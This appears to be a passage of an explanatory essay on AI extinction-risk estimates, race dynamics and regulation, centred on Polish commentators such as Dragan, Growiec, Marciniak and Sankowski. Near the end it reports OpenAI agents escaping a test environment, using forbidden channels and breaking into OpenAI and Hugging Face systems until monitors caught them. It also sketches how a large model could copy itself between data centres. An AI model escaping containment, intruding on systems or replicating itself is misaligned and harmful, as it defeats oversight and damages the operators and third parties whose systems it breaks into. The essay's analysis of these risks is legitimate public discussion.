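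People could also lose control without any conflict, by handing decisions to AI one after another until they can no longer take them back. Durka mentions research suggesting that people who use AI tools every day think less critically, though the study he cites relied on workers' own reports. In TubeGraph's summary of his debate with Dragan, Jacek Dukaj defines intelligence as operations on symbols, which built up over generations into processes that no single mind could follow. By that account, people depended on things that none of them fully understood long before computers. But those processes relied on people who could refuse to go along with them, and a bank that replaces all its clerks with software loses that check.

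## How likely does Dragan think catastrophe is, and can it be avoided?

Dragan gives no probability of catastrophe in the written accounts of his views, including Zalewski's review for PTI, the text from the Women in Tech Summit and TubeGraph's summary of the debate with Jacek Dukaj. He may have given one in his hours of recorded interviews.

In the debate, which probably took place in the winter of 2023–24, he made a forecast in words rather than as a probability. By TubeGraph's account, he predicted that people would learn to reproduce the brain in silicon before they could travel far into space, because space travel is the harder problem. By then, humanity would have left "the meat stage" behind and been replaced by beings with no biological matter. That prediction was firm, but he was more tentative on a related point, saying it was "possible" that nobody would need to re-engineer the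 human body because better options would exist by then. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 contain no comparable forecast, so they don't show whether he has become more or less worried.

It is unclear whether this forecast describes a catastrophe, because TubeGraph's summary fits two different outcomes. People might copy their own brains into machines and carry on living there, so that humanity survives in a different form, or machines might take over and people might die out.

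Dragan also reminded the audience that extinction is the rule for species. More than 99% of the species that ever lived have indeed died out, but this is a poor guide to the risk from AI because it gives no timescale. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years. If the risk were constant, it would be about one in a million per year, or one in 10,000 per century. Extinction would then be almost certain eventually but very unlikely in anyone's lifetime. A much higher estimate for this century needs a reason specific to AI.

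### Fifty per cent of what, and by when?

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives more definite estimates. He puts the chance that humanity loses control of AI systems within five years at 50%, and the chance that most of the population dies at 22%. eGospodarka.pl's *Czy AI wymknie się spod kontroli w ciągu 5 lat?* ("Will AI slip out of control within five years?") reported these figures on 28 November 2026, drawing on Eli Saslow's *Looking for the Formula to Stop an Apocalypse* in The New York Times. Winer gave up a planned career in theoretical physics in 2024 to join the centre, an eight-person nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Its staff look for mathematical ways to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They worry, among other things, that a model might behave well only because it has detected a test.

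The 50% estimate is useful because it comes with both an event and a period. By late 2031 it should be clear whether people have lost control, provided they agree beforehand whether an AI system escaping for a few hours counts. The period matters because people who give different percentages may agree about the risk. If the risk is the same every year, 50% over five years means about 13% a year, and 75% over ten years.

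It is unclear whether the 22% covers the same five years. If it does, and such a disaster could happen only after a loss of control, Winer's estimates imply a 44% chance (0.22 ÷ 0.50) that a loss of control would kill most people. If the 22% covers a longer period, under the same assumption, that chance would be between 22% and 44%, because the chance of losing control during the longer period must be at least 50% and could be close to 100%.

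Losing most of the population is also different from extinction. If half of today's eight billion people died, about four billion would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would count as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover.

Other warnings in the Polish press in 2026 are less complete. The headline of Rzeczpospolita's *Scenariusz rodem z „Terminatora”. Eksperci ostrzegają przed niekontrolowaną AI* (2026) ("A scenario straight out of 'Terminator'") gives a former OpenAI researcher's 70% estimate of the risk of extinction, but no time frame. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a time frame but no probability. According to Petryszyn (2026), in *AI może nas wszystkich zabić do końca dekady* ("AI may kill us all by the end of the decade"),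 Coxon wrote of a real but unspoken fear in the industry that AI could kill everyone before 2030, where "could" might mean 1% or 60%. These people can't be ranked from gloomiest to calmest based on such statements. All the numbers are also personal judgements, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to count.

### Can anybody slow it down?

According to TubeGraph's summary of the debate, it was Dukaj who thought that nobody could stop AI and that only a catastrophe that returned humanity to the Stone Age would. The summary also includes a remark that AI's role as a tool is not an equilibrium, so a disturbance could quickly leave AI controlling people, but it doesn't make clear who said this. There is no dated statement from Dragan on whether regulation would help or whether competition makes it futile. The closest he comes to a practical proposal is a suggestion to fund his colleagues'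 research, which Zalewski mentions in his complaint about the television interview of late 2025. Zalewski doesn't say what the research was.

Dukaj's claim is harder to defend after 2026 than when he made it. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

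So a leading company can stop its most important work, at least for eleven days. But OpenAI chose to do this itself, after its own accident, and a long pause would cost it far more. A made-up example shows why. Two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both go slowly or both race, they split it evenly, but if only one races, it takes 90 and leaves the other 10. The risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the whole market is 5% if both go slowly, 15% if one races and 20% if both do. Multiplying each company's share by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives what it can expect to earn:

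| | The rival goes slowly | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company goes slowly | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| The company races | 76.5 | 40 |

The company earns more by racing, whatever the rival does. But if both race, each gets 40, less than the 47.5 each would get if both went slowly. A rule binding both would leave both better off, which is one reason a company might ask for a law instead of slowing down by itself.

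The result also depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If one company racing alone brought a 50% risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff from racing against a slow rival would be only 45, and it would do better to go slowly too. So estimates like Winer's could affect the race if the people running the companies believed them.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September. Czarnecka notes in her interview with Piotr Sankowski that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.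 If a company would otherwise produce such a model every six months, this would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half, or by less if its staff used the wait to prepare.

The main obstacle so far has been political. Geekweek's *AI może zgotować koniec ludzkości. Trump uznał obawy ekspertów za mistyfikację* reported that in mid-September Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. A few days later Chrabota (2026), in *AI zaczyna być zagrożeniem jak atom. Potrzebne są podobne ograniczenia*, called for limits on AI like those on nuclear technology. He cited the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who complains that the administration has neither competent people nor suitable tools to judge the risks. When asked about the warnings, Trump replied that America was ahead of China.

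David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be using regulation for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and paperwork that might put a small competitor out of business. But his objection is about who should write the rules, and doesn't show that slowing down is unnecessary. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

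Trump's answer about China describes the same problem as the example of the two companies, but between countries. An American law alone would not bind Chinese developers, and neither government is likely to accept limits unless it can check that the other is following them. This makes a long slowdown difficult, and at the end of 2026 perhaps unlikely, but "impossible" is too strong.

### Three other Polish answers

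Jakub Growiec, Marcin Marciniak and Piotr Sankowski have all answered the same question in public. None of them is replying to Dragan.

Growiec is the most pessimistic. In a February 2025 essay, he argues that people would very probably lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do practically any mental work a person can, and that this would threaten humanity's existence. He points to the lack of control over what happens inside these systems and to their abilities, which keep improving as developers make the systems bigger. He also quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than the human brain does. Competition also keeps developers racing. If he is right, the safe course is to stop before anyone builds such a system.

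The best answer to Growiec is that people can control a system from the outside without controlling what happens inside it. OpenAI could not read everything in the model that reached the internet, but it could stop the training. Growiec's argument holds only if a much more capable system would foresee and prevent such a halt. That may well be true, but it depends on the system's goals and on how much developers can learn from weaker systems first. The competition he describes also makes his own remedy harder to carry out.

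Marciniak, a mathematician and dean at the University of Gdańsk, suspects that warnings about AI are marketing. In naTemat.pl's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI take control of the world?", 21 September 2026), he observes that they usually come just as a company announces a new model, and says a sceptic should ask whether this is a coincidence or a clever campaign. He doesn't deny that the models are powerful or that they could be dangerous.

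But such coincidences are easy to find. Suppose the leading companies together make 25 announcements a year, at random times. More than 60% of days would then fall within a week of one, so most warnings would look well timed even if nobody had planned them. Some of the people giving warnings also have no AI model to sell. Winer works for a nonprofit, and Dragan does not sell a chatbot, though he has a book to promote. A warning could also be correct even if a company timed it for publicity.

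Marciniak himself describes the evidence that is most awkward for his position. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got around the limits of their test environment and reached the internet. They communicated through forbidden channels and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stopped only when monitoring systems detected them and the security team stepped in. Marciniak points out that this was not a takeover and that people could shut the agents down in the end, but he concedes that the reaction was not immediate. He is right that people kept control, but the case shows that the ability to shut down an AI system is of limited use until someone notices the need to do so.

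Sankowski was blunter. When Czarnecka asked him whether we are all going to die, he replied that we certainly are, of old age. He thinks AI won't kill everyone, because people control it and decide how to use it, though they may use it for bad purposes. He called Coxon incompetent and particularly disputed the idea that AI will copy itself between computers like a virus, saying that language models are too big for that.

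His first reason assumes that people will stay in control, but Coxon was worried that they might not. Czarnecka pointed out to Sankowski that Coxon doesn't think current models are clever enough to cause extinction. Coxon warns about a continued race with no international body to control its pace.

The argument from size is better, but it applies mainly to ordinary computers. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Transferring it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, and a laptop couldn't run it at any useful speed. Between data centres, at 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take less than 14 minutes, and the receiving machines might well be able to run it. A large model would therefore spread much less easily than a virus, but it would need only a few sites that could run it. It would also have to get into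 them, and a quotation that Polityka printed with the interview describes AI models as already very effective at attacking computer systems.
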